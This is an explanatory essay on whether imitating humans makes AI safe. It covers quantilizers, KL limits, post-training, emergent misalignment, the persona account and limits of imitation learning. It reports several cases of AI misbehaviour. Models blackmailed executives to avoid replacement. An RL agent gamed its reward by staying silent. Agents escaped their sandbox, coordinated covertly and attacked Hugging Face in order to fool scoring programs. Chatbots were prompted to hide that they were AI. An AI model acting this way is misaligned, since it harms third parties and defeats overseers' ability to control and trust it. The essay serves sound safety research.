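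But that calculation assumes a perfect copy of the human. Suppose the imitation's own errors raise the risk of disaster to one in 1,000. Quantilizing can multiply the risk from those errors as well as the risk from the human, so the bound is then 10%, and it may be reached if the disastrous actions have high scores. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions are supposed to come from, which is the main difficulty for a human imitation.

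Language models are a natural source of actions. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building a quantilizer by sampling from a suitably conditioned model. A simple approximation is to generate several drafts and keep the best, as in Pagan's experiments with 20 social media replies. The chosen reply is then at most 20 times as likely to be harmful as a single draft, because a harmful reply can be chosen only if it appears among the 20.

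The bound applies to one choice. If the email program quantilizes each message separately with q = 0.5, a scheme that takes 20 messages can become up to about a million (2²⁰) times as likely. There would then be no useful limit on the probability of a one-in-a-million scheme, even though each message looked like one of the owner's better efforts. The designers could rank complete plans instead, but that would require an imitation that is accurate about complete plans, and errors build up over long tasks. Cohen said in the 2019 thread that he liked quantilization a lot, and he wanted to find out whether it could handle a series of actions and whether it would work with an approximate human policy.

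Carey examined another assumption behind Taylor's guarantee, which is that the effects the score leaves out can be arbitrarily bad but not arbitrarily good. If they could also be arbitrarily good, the human's actions might look acceptable on average only because large unmeasured benefits offset large unmeasured harms. A quantilizer that chose the actions with the best scores could then cause the harms without the benefits. Carey proved that if the omitted effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

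He tested quantilizers in three simulations with deliberately faulty scores. In one, a hopping robot received points for leaning forward, though the real aim was to travel without falling. An RL system trained on the faulty score leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, another RL system earned points by trapping the ball between two bumpers and letting it bounce indefinitely, but the designers didn't want it to play that way.

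Quantilizers did better on the real aim than the RL systems in all three simulations. They clearly beat ordinary imitation only with the hopping robot, and only when q was 0.01. Imitation did somewhat better in the other two simulations. Pinball was the only simulation in which quantilizers should, in theory, have had an advantage, but the programs had to learn from a limited number of human games and could only approximate a true quantilizer.

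### Why staying close to an imitation may not be enough

To keep an RL-trained language model close to the original imitation, developers usually penalize the KL divergence between the two, with the RL system as the source. This penalty rules out any action the imitation gives zero probability, but very few actions have a probability of exactly zero under an imitation.

An RL system that was certain to forward the inbox on one occasion would have a divergence of only ln 1,000, or about 6.9, from the earlier program that forwards it one time in a thousand. Its divergence from the real owner, who would never forward it, would be infinite. Limiting the system's total divergence from the program to 10 would therefore not prevent the disaster.

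In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues proved a more general result about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every policy a computer could carry out. Each candidate policy has a counterpart that behaves the same way until something new happens, then does whatever earns the most reward. Both policies fit the recordings equally well, because the recordings don't include the new event.

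The second policy takes longer to describe, so the imitator gives it less weight. If its description needs 30 extra binary digits, enough to specify the event and the reward, its weight is about a billionth of the first policy's. A pure imitation would almost never act on it, which is why Cohen and Hutter can consider pure imitation safe. But an RL system searches for behaviour that earns more reward, and switching to this policy adds at most about 30 × ln 2, or 21, to its KL divergence over the rest of its life. If developers allowed a divergence of 0.01 per action, a copy that took 1,000 actions a day would accumulate enough unused allowance to switch in about two days.

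Collecting more recordings hardly helps. It leaves fewer simple events that have never happened before, but Cohen and colleagues proved that this improvement becomes extraordinarily slow. They give the example of self-driving cars, which still meet unfamiliar road conditions even after their developers have collected enormous amounts of data.

The theorem shows that dangerous policies exist within the limit, but an RL system would have to be very capable to find the worst of them. Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens with a real model by training an RL agent based on Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the original Mixtral played the student. The agent received more reward when another program rated the student's replies as positive. The researchers capped the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral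 at 10 in some runs and 20 in others.

With a cap of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned half the maximum reward. The agent also removed blank lines to fit more of these replies into the conversation. With a cap of 10, it shifted toward the same behavior but kept the student silent less reliably. When GPT-3.5 compared conversations, it rated the original model's teaching above the agent's 85% of the time with a cap of 10 and 89% with a cap of 20.

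Most of the divergence came at the beginning, when the agent switched to silence. After a few empty messages, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent added very little divergence. In longer conversations with the same cap on total divergence, silence was about as common or more common. Developers who look only at the average divergence per word would therefore see it fall even though the behaviour had not improved.

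A cap of 10 lets an agent adopt a pattern of behaviour that the imitation assigns a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubted that teachers repeatedly say nothing to a student in anywhere near that share of real conversations. If they are right, Mixtral assigned this behaviour too high a probability, and the agent exploited the error. Silence is a mild failure, though, and the experiment didn't test whether a stronger agent would find a catastrophic strategy.

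Limiting the total variation distance would be worse than limiting the KL divergence. With a total variation limit of 0.01, an RL system could take its highest-scoring action 1% of the time, even if the imitation were perfect and the human would never take that action. A KL limit would at least rule that out for a perfect imitation.

Cohen and colleagues proposed using the cautious imitator from the 2021 paper as the reference point. As long as the true human policy is among its remaining candidates, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. An RL system that stays within a given KL divergence of the imitator is therefore within the same divergence of the real human. If even one remaining candidate gives zero probability to the owner forwarding the inbox, forwarding it would exceed the limit, however large the reward.

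Sometimes this leaves the system with nothing it is allowed to do, so it has to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues expected such a system to be "decently superhuman" but not as good as an unrestricted one. They could not test it because they had no practical way to approximate the cautious imitator. Comparing several separately trained models might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues were reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe was possible, since all the models might miss the same explanation of the human's behaviour.

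Google DeepMind was sceptical of the broader approach of making an AI pursue its target less hard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that this restricts planning and execution everywhere, including where there is no danger, and would therefore reduce performance too much. The paper is more favourable to limiting how far ahead the training rewards extend. It cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which language model agents trained this way, with approval feedback on their actions, avoided multi-step cheating strategies. This method still uses a score and doesn't require the agent to resemble a human.

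## Are today's language models safe because they imitate people?

Today's language models are first trained to imitate human writing, which probably explains many of their good habits and some of their bad ones. Developers then train them further with rewards, so their behavior is only limited evidence of whether a pure imitation would be safe.

### From predicting text to earning rewards

In the first stage, called *pre-training*, a developer trains the model to predict each next word in an enormous collection of text, the same objective used to fit the email program to its owner's replies. The result is a *base model*, which imitates everyone who wrote the text, including novelists, programmers and people arguing on forums. If someone types a request, a base model may add more text of the same kind instead of doing what was asked, because it has learned to continue documents. *From Tokens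 To Agents* (2026) explains that it also reproduces the misinformation and abuse in its training text.

A base model can act as a crude assistant if the prompt looks like the transcript of a helpful conversation. To make it more dependable, developers continue with *post-training*, which usually starts by training the model to imitate example conversations. InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI, learned from about 13,000 examples written by people. Modern systems often use millions, some written by other models, so these systems imitate other models as well as people.

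Developers then train the models with rewards. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare several answers to the same request, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers also reward models for results that a program can check, such as a correct answer to a maths problem. This reinforcement learning brings back the score that Cohen's proposal leaves out. Language models also imitate internet writers, who were not chosen for being happy and earnest as the people in his proposal would be.

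### Less human after training

Post-training makes models slightly worse at predicting what people do. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses, to compare how well base models and their post-trained versions predicted each response. The base model predicted better in almost every comparison. The average gap was small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations depending on the kind of post-training, but it grew in newer models. In Qwen, a family of openly available models, the gap for assistants trained to follow instructions rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

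Post-training reduced the models' resemblance to people most on tasks about language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that a base model may learn people's reasoning shortcuts and biases from their writing, and that training for correct answers then overwrites these habits.

Another possible cause is that developers use so much artificial text in post-training. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, showed that the same thing can happen when people write all the answers and make all the judgements. Under the usual form of preference training, the ideal result is:

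new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

Here r is the reward, which measures how much people like the answer, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose people give brief answers 70% of the time and thorough ones 30%, and a model matches these rates exactly. If people's preference for thoroughness makes the exponential factor four times as large for thorough answers, the weights become 0.7 for brief answers and 1.2 for thorough ones. After training, the model gives thorough answers 63% of the time. Its total variation distance from people has risen from 0 to 0.33, so the best possible judge, shown a single answer, could tell whether a person or the model wrote it about two times in three.

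A model that imitates people perfectly will stop doing so if it is then trained with a reward that favors some of the things people say over others. Yuan and colleagues tested this by training small models on answers that people had written and voted on. The models predicted new human answers best when all the training answers had equal weight. They did worse when popular answers had more weight, when unpopular answers had more weight, and when the same unequal weights were assigned at random.

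None of this makes a model dangerous. People may want an assistant to be more patient than they are, and training for patience would make it less human but more pleasant to use. But Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is safe depends on the system staying close to people, so post-training weakens the argument. The average effects are also weak evidence about very rare actions, which matter more for safety than a tendency to write long answers.

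Developers could reverse some of the loss by training models directly on human answers again, which is how Yuan and colleagues recovered the most human-like behaviour. Training on human choices had similarly made Centaur better at predicting people. But a company selling an assistant has little reason to do this, since its customers are paying for good answers.

### Characters learned from text

After post-training, a language model may still be imitating a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, think pre-training teaches a model to simulate a huge range of characters. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they give the example of a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what he wants and what he might do about it. They think post-training then selects and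 refines one character, a helpful assistant.

Some evidence that language models imitate people comes from their odd mistakes. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It is hard to think of a reward that would have taught it to say this, but a human shopkeeper might well say something similar. Researchers have also found evidence inside the networks. A pattern of internal activity separates the assistant from other characters, and the same pattern already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

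If this account is right, imitation contributes to safety. The assistant is built from descriptions of conscientious people, and its faults should mostly be familiar ones, such as ambition or resentment, which researchers know how to look for. But the training text also describes many villains, whom the model could imitate instead.

Marks and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. The model then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. On the character account, it happens because someone who secretly plants security holes is more likely than other people to be malicious, so each training example is evidence about what kind of character the assistant is.

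A simplified calculation shows how quickly that evidence could add up. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the assistant is honest, and a malicious programmer is 50 times as likely as an honest one to write a particular piece of insecure code. After one example, the odds are about 2 to 1 in favour of honesty. After two, they are about 25 to 1 in favour of malice. Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the rule fits the finding that training on the same code no longer made the model broadly malicious when researchers changed the requests to ask explicitly for insecure code. An honest programmer would also write insecure code if asked, so the code was no longer strong evidence of malice.

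A team studying emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o found more direct evidence. One pattern of internal activity became stronger in the misaligned models, and adjusting it could increase or reduce the bad behaviour. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters.

Fictional machines are another source of bad examples. When someone began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, a standard example in writing about AI catastrophe. Marks and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. Cohen's household would avoid much of this because its recordings would show chosen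 people at work and few fictional machines.

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the characters a model plays explain everything it does. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. When the model continued the message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, so the assistant's preferences were affecting the user's words. Across many versions of this test, the base model typically gave both results about equal probability.

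They also think that much more RL could give a model goals that don't belong to any character. They didn't notice their account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but they call this an impression, not a measurement.

### Blackmail as role-play

In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described tests in which models worked for fictional companies and could send emails by themselves. In the best-known test, a model with access to embarrassing information about an executive learned that it was due to be replaced. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time, and the lowest rate among the leading models it listed was 79%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these models did well on ordinary safety tests and misbehaved only when they had autonomy and conflicting goals.

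One explanation is that the models were playing a part. An AI that faces shutdown and discovers a compromising secret sounds like the opening of a thriller, and a good predictor of text would continue it as one. Cohen and Hutter thought this kind of mistake unlikely unless somebody deliberately started a story, but these tests came close to doing that. And while an author can describe a conquest without knowing how to carry it out, writing a convincing threat is most of what blackmail requires. If a program sends whatever the model writes, the victim receives the threat whether or not the model was playing a part.

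In May 2026, Anthropic adopted a version of this explanation, attributing the blackmail to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (The Next Web, 2026). According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company said that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. This is a developer's account of its own product, but it is consistent with the experiment on descriptions of good and bad AIs. If it is correct, imitation caused the problem, and later training failed to fix it.

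Later training may have fixed this misbehavior in some models. *From 8B to Frontier* tested 22 models in simulated scenarios involving blackmail, espionage and murder. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and three recent Claude models misbehaved in at most 1% of runs under every set of instructions, even when told that no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 still reached 100% in the murder scenario. The recent OpenAI and Anthropic models probably improved more because of post-training than because they imitate people more closely.

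It is hard to know how far these good results extend, because the scenarios were famous by then and the newer models may have recognised them. In Anthropic's original tests, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real.

### What would a person have done?

Nobody appears to have put people through the same scenario, so we don't know whether a blackmail rate of 96% is inhuman. The human rate would depend on what the people were told. An office worker who really faced dismissal might almost never resort to blackmail, whereas a volunteer asked to play an AI facing shutdown might do it cheerfully, as part of the game. A model that behaves like the volunteer may be a very good imitation of a person playing a role, but to be safe it has to behave like a decent office worker.

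*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) summarises the closest comparison with people, a 2025 experiment on obedience in which participants delegated tasks to other people or to machines. The machines were substantially more likely than the human delegates to carry out fully unethical instructions, which suggests that they lacked some ordinary human reluctance. However, developers train assistants to follow instructions, so the experiment can't show whether a pure imitation would have refused as often as people did.

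*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared moral opinions by asking people and models to rate the same actions from extremely unethical to extremely ethical. But the blackmail tests suggest that a system can condemn an action in a questionnaire and still take it when given a job.

More often, experimenters study only machines. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested a theory of human misconduct on 420 teams of AI agents. Each agent had a programming task in which one of the five tests contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could not pass all five honestly. No people took part, although programmers could easily have done the same tasks. We would learn far more about imitation from the results if we knew how often programmers would cheat under the same pressure.

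*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes a broader complaint about research on *scheming*, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It compares this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language, when researchers relied too much on anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in the animals. A human comparison group would not fix all of these faults, but it would show which kinds of misbehaviour people share with AI.

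### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious misbehaviour of 2026 came from systems that had undergone extensive reinforcement learning. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around these restrictions, communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

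METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' messages and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack.

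The agents were trying to get passing scores on their tasks. An employee of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things." Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these 198. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. They joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks, but at least one refused and called the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, METR's post on the forum LessWrong.

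OpenAI largely blames RL for the incident. The company reviewed the training of the models involved and found that the training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one case, an agent asked to recreate a piece of software got hold of the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. Cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems both became more common during the training runs that led to the incident. The model most responsible for the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent.

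METR could not confirm this part of the story because the earlier training incidents were outside the scope of its investigation and it did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to let outside researchers check, after such incidents, whether particular RL runs had reinforced the misbehaviour.

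The attack therefore does not test pure imitation, so it is not fair evidence against Cohen's proposal. It is evidence, though, against the idea that today's models are safe because they started as imitations of people. Some of these agents still sounded very human. When one found the others, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." But what the agents had learned about human behaviour in pre-training did not stop most of those on the message board from joining a crime.

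The incident is also the closest so far to the crowd of copies that Cohen imagined. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. People in a good team do the same, so a faithful copy of a cooperative household might organise itself just as quickly. We still don't know whether the copy would be as reluctant as the household to break the law.

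Researchers could learn more by giving the same tasks to versions of one model saved before and after RL. They would have to count attempts as well as successes, since an earlier version might stay within its limits only because it lacked the skill to escape. They would also have to keep the instructions the same. OpenAI ran the July tests without the safeguards it gives customers. In later experiments, when it used the instructions and software from its public products, its models' tendency to compromise computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

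### Convincing and safe

A system's ability to pass for human is separate from how it behaves, and passing can itself do harm. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of online romance scams, had chatbots pose as people in conversations with volunteers. The models had safeguards requiring them to disclose that they were AI, but a single instruction to have a realistic conversation without revealing this overrode those safeguards.

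The table below gives one system for each combination of passing and safety. "Safe" refers only to the use described, because the same model may be harmless in a chat window and dangerous with access to someone's email. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in San Diego with its persona prompt. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) quotes a run of the blackmail test in which GPT-4.5 drafted an extortion email.

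Wellyanto and colleagues tested an imitation of a particular man on his friends. The imitation could only chat, and a facilitator watched every session and could stop it if private information came up. This is the less certain of the two Turing test passes, because the experiment was so small.

Among the systems that fail the Turing test, ELIZA is safe largely because it can only print short replies. Judges usually identified GPT-4o as a machine when it had no persona, and there is no obvious reason why the retraining that made it malicious would have made it more convincing as a human. Nobody appears to have published a Turing test of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so it is not included here.

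| | Safe in this use | Not safe in this use |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes as human in conversation** | AI imitation of one man, chatting with his friends under supervision | GPT-4.5, handling email in a simulated company |
| **Does not pass** | ELIZA, printing replies from simple rules | GPT-4o, after retraining that caused emergent misalignment |

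## Is an imitation that falls short still useful?

An imperfect imitation of a person can be useful for work that people have done many times before, and for jobs such as teaching, where a rough likeness to a person is part of what is wanted. It is much less suited to work that takes months of learning. It also has to compete with systems trained to get a high score, which may become dangerous before anyone can imitate people well enough.

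### Beating Shusaku and copying him

Yudkowsky thought it would be easier to beat the Go master Shusaku than to copy him undetectably. A reader known as Eli explained in his notes on the argument that imitation is "a very exact target", but there are many ways to be equally skilled.

Suppose a position offers three equally strong moves, and Shusaku would choose one of them 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A program that picks among the three at random plays just as well as he does. But after 20 such positions, the evidence that the player isn't Shusaku would typically be more than 10,000 to 1.

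Developers have since built Go programs both to beat people and to copy them. By 2017, programs that learned by playing against themselves were stronger than any human. In July 2024, KataGo, a later program of this kind, gained a second network trained on human games. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, this network predicts the moves of players of different ranks and can also predict professional games by historical year. The year settings go back to 1800, according to the forum announcement *KataGo v1.15.x*, so a user can choose a professional from Shusaku's time, but not Shusaku himself.

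Even this looser imitation is imperfect. KataGo's release notes, *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, compare the network's predictions to a top player's first instinct and describe them as less accurate for very strong players, who read many moves ahead. Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players’ Moves*, made the network's play more human-like by adjusting for each move's distance from the previous one, so the network had apparently missed part of the pattern in where people play next. They also got closest to the desired strength with a compromise between always choosing the most likely move and choosing moves randomly at the predicted rates. An exact copy would not need this compromise, because choosing moves at a player's true rates reproduces that player's strength.

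Statistical analysis could also do the judging in place of a scholar. *On Move Pattern Trends in a Large Go Games Corpus* (2012) found that statistics from a sample of someone's games give quite reliable estimates of the player's strength, style and active period. Nobody appears to have tested a copy of Shusaku on experts, but the evidence from Go so far supports Yudkowsky.

Go also gives some idea of what RL adds to human examples. *KataGo v1.15.x* recounts that programs trained on human games had reached the low to middle dan ranks, which are strong amateur grades, well before self-play took over. Some reached 4 or 5 dan on a public server. Self-play then produced programs that beat the best professionals. The comparison isn't clean, because the self-play programs search through possible continuations and the imitations played without looking ahead. But training by imitation also doesn't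 reward a strong move that people never play, whereas self-play rewards it when it leads to a win.

### A small target

In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, Dai said he expected dangerous AI to arrive before safe imitations. He thought engineers would probably use a crude learning method and a lot of computing power to produce a general AI, which, once intelligent, could work out how people behave from relatively little data. Building an imitation would take far more recordings of people, because the crude method would have to learn human behavior from them directly.

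Cohen answered that Dai was comparing a general system with a specialised one. He said the crude method could instead produce a general predictor, which could then learn about the household efficiently. He thought a good predictor was probably easier to find than a general AI, since intelligence also requires prediction. Language models have since supported part of his reply, because after pre-training they need relatively few examples to learn to respond like an assistant.

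Dai suggested that RL agents reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitations did because the RL agents could ignore irrelevant details of human behavior.

Cohen thought games were a special case. A game-playing agent usually assumes that the other players behave roughly as it does, so its own policy gives it a model of them with almost no extra work. An agent trying to take over the world wouldn't have this advantage, and it would also have to predict how people would respond to many plans it never carried out. By contrast, a copy of the household whose job is to say whether anything in a video looks suspicious doesn't need to predict how the household would run a spy ring.

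He accepted that RL needs much less data than imitation for chess, and somewhat less for driving, but he still thought that an agent would need a good model of human strategy to take over the world. Dai granted this for the sake of argument, but thought an AI might find a way to kill everyone without understanding people very well.

Cohen later wrote h for the amount of training needed to predict people well, and d for the extra training an agent needs to take over the world. An imitation that can do a household's work needs about h, and the dangerous agent needs h + d. Cohen thought d was much smaller than h.

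If h is 100 and d is 5, a careful team finishes before a reckless one working at the same speed, but the reckless team overtakes it by working more than 5% faster. If Dai is right that a crude model of people is enough, and such a model takes only 60 units, the dangerous agent needs 65. The careful team must then work about 54% faster to finish at the same time. So on Cohen's figures, imitation need not come second, but the careful team has very little time to put the copies to work.

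Events up to 2026 fit Dai's order better than Cohen's. Agents trained heavily with RL have already broken into a real company, and nobody has built anything like the household. But those agents began as models trained to imitate human writing, and breaking into a company is far easier than taking over the world.

### Learning from a textbook

Cohen removed textbook learning from his list of jobs because Dai noticed a problem in the version where the household takes over whenever the program is uncertain.

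The copies work much faster than the household, so the people who step in won't have read most of what the copies have. Suppose a copy finishes an accounting textbook and then calls in a person who hasn't read it. She acts like someone who doesn't know accounting, and the program treats her action as the correct answer. Over time, this favours candidate policies that forget whatever the real people haven't seen.

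Cohen thought the other jobs would still be possible even if people had time to review only the last 100 or so actions and observations. How much that covers depends on what counts as an action. If an action is a keystroke, as in his original post, 100 of them come to about 20 words, but if it is a whole email, they might cover a week's work.

Freezing the policy would avoid these misleading corrections, but the copy would then miss whatever its human learns later. In professional Go, for example, self-taught programs were changing how people thought about the game around 2017 and 2018. The developer who announced the human-trained network describes a sharp change in its predictions around that time for an early corner invasion known as the 3-3 invasion. A copy frozen in 2016 would have kept playing the old way while the professional it imitated changed.

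### Copying a player's progress

A frozen policy can still respond to what it has observed since training, because its next action depends on its whole history. It could therefore learn in some sense, if it picked up from the original recordings how a person's behaviour changes with study. In 2025, Cole Wyeth and Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera, began an argument that was mainly about whether this would work in practice.

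Wyeth proposed giving a person a slightly smarter AI adviser, training an AI to imitate the person as she works with that adviser, and repeating. He relied on Cohen and Hutter's conclusion that pure imitation is probably safe. Byrnes objected that even the first imitation would lose something essential. It might capture what a person can do today, but not how she works out new things over weeks and months.

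Byrnes's example was AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Suppose engineers stop its training at a rating of 2500, about the level of a grandmaster. They then train another network on the whole record of AlphaZero's improvement from 0 to 2500, freeze it, and ask it to continue the pattern up to 3500. By the standard rating formula, a player at 3500 would score about 99.7% against one at 2500. Byrnes argued that copying the 2500-rated player is easy, but that the frozen network would not discover how to play at 3500 by extending the record.

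Wyeth agreed that this was "certainly false" for current methods. He thought a future imitation might manage it if it could use a chess simulator and play about as many games as AlphaZero does. Gwern Branwen suggested that a language model could write out its search as text, listing a position, looking a few moves ahead and correcting its first estimate. Further training on the corrections would then improve its play. Byrnes did not particularly object, but said his concern was with the system that updates the network's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts.

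If that system rewards results, Cohen and Hutter's argument no longer covers the whole process. Byrnes imagined a Pac-Man program trained on games played by people who were kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps learning from its score, it will soon stop being kind. Wyeth wanted to avoid this by using imitation throughout, so that the system would learn new things only as the human it imitates would.

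Byrnes replied that anyone who could build such a system would hardly need the rest of Wyeth's plan. They could copy one person and run a million copies at a hundred times human speed, which is close to what Cohen suggested in 2019. Wyeth doubted that a copy would stay faithful for a thousand years of its own time, since no human has lived that long. He expected many shorter parallel runs to be powerful but less capable than the alternatives, and he also wanted a way to exceed human ability.

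### Can notes replace learning?

Byrnes developed the argument in March 2026 in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He thinks language models can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, and also Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. But he thinks they can't imitate the learning that happens during that month, at least not well enough to predict how someone would spend years building a field that doesn't appear in the training data. Unlike Joe's brain, which changes as he learns, a frozen network's weights stay fixed.

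This objection doesn't apply to Cohen's idealised learner. With unlimited computing power, a learner that considers every possible program would eventually find one that learns just as Joe does. Byrnes accepts this, but real networks are limited to a much narrower range of programs.

Byrnes imagines training a language model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then giving it textbooks on the subject without changing its weights. He predicts it could not build on what the books teach. The model passes the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each word, and he thinks understanding the later chapters takes more successive steps than those layers allow. Writing notes would not help, he argues, because the model has to read its own notes "with fresh eyes" every time it writes another word.

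A commenter disagreed about the notes, arguing that a long chain of them might get around the limit because a model's early layers can use a written conclusion in the next pass. RL could also teach the model to write explanations suited to its own way of reading. This may well work, but a copy trained this way would no longer be a pure imitation. The same commenter thought AI research might be automated without the models learning anything new as deep as linear algebra, because they already know so much from training.

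Another reader worried that ten years earlier, the same reasoning would have ruled out systems that do eight hours of expert programming in an unfamiliar code base. Byrnes answered that someone who has already read two billion lines of code can do such work without real learning. That is plausible, but it makes his claim harder to test, because he can attribute any success to the model's training data. Removing linear algebra from that data would be a fairer test, and he says nobody has tried it.

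Engineers may also find ways to update a model's weights with little computation while it works. One commenter cited a February 2026 method from Sakana, an AI company, that turns a document into changes to the model almost instantly. Byrnes did not think this was the open-ended learning he meant. His argument concerns what imitation alone can teach language models, and he stressed that it doesn't show that they are stupid or could never become superintelligent.

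### Jobs that need only a partial copy

For some jobs, an imperfect imitation of a human is more useful than superhuman skill. A weak Go player learns little from a perfect move that she could never have found. The KataGo developers suggest using the network trained on human play to choose which mistakes to review, so that a player can skip those that even a somewhat stronger person would probably make. The network can also serve as a practice opponent at a chosen level. Neither use requires an imitation that would fool an expert. However, one forum user worried that human-like programs would make cheating harder to catch, since a cheat's moves would no longer look like a computer's.

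In other jobs, resembling a human hardly matters. A company that needs a spreadsheet cares whether the figures are right, not whether it can tell who made it. One way to measure the quality of the work is a blind comparison, in which a professional and the AI get the same brief and a client chooses between the results without knowing who produced which. A Turing judge instead tries to tell which result is the AI's, and the better work may be easier to identify as a machine's, as it was with one pair of picture-captioning models.

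In a blind comparison, the client sees only the finished work, so she can't tell whether the AI copied a security hole into the code or obtained the data illegally. She also can't tell from a single assignment whether the worker would do better after six months in the job.

That ability to improve may explain much of the difference between a useful tool and a replacement for an employee. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that companies outside software had been slow to adopt AI because the models lacked necessary abilities, not because new technology always spreads slowly. He quoted Byrnes's observation that skilled, experienced immigrants join a new economy almost at once. The comparison gives his argument some support, but immigrants also arrive with references and can be held responsible for mistakes. Patel was also writing before the 2026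 models came out.

A partial copy could probably handle some of the jobs that Cohen listed, such as routine monitoring, ordinary code and reports to a boss, if people had recorded similar work and someone checked unusual cases. Managing others is harder, because a manager has to keep learning from how her staff behave. Work that requires new ideas is harder still. Operators could improve the output somewhat by choosing the best of several drafts, as a quantilizer does, but they could choose only from drafts that the imitation was already fairly likely to produce.

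The copies may be least suited to policing AI development, the job Cohen wanted them for. The developers they watched would keep inventing new methods, and the developers' AI systems might improve even faster. Operators could record the household again every month and retrain the copies on what its members had learned. But at a hundred times human speed, each copy would work for more than eight years of its own time between updates, using methods its opponents had already had a month to study.
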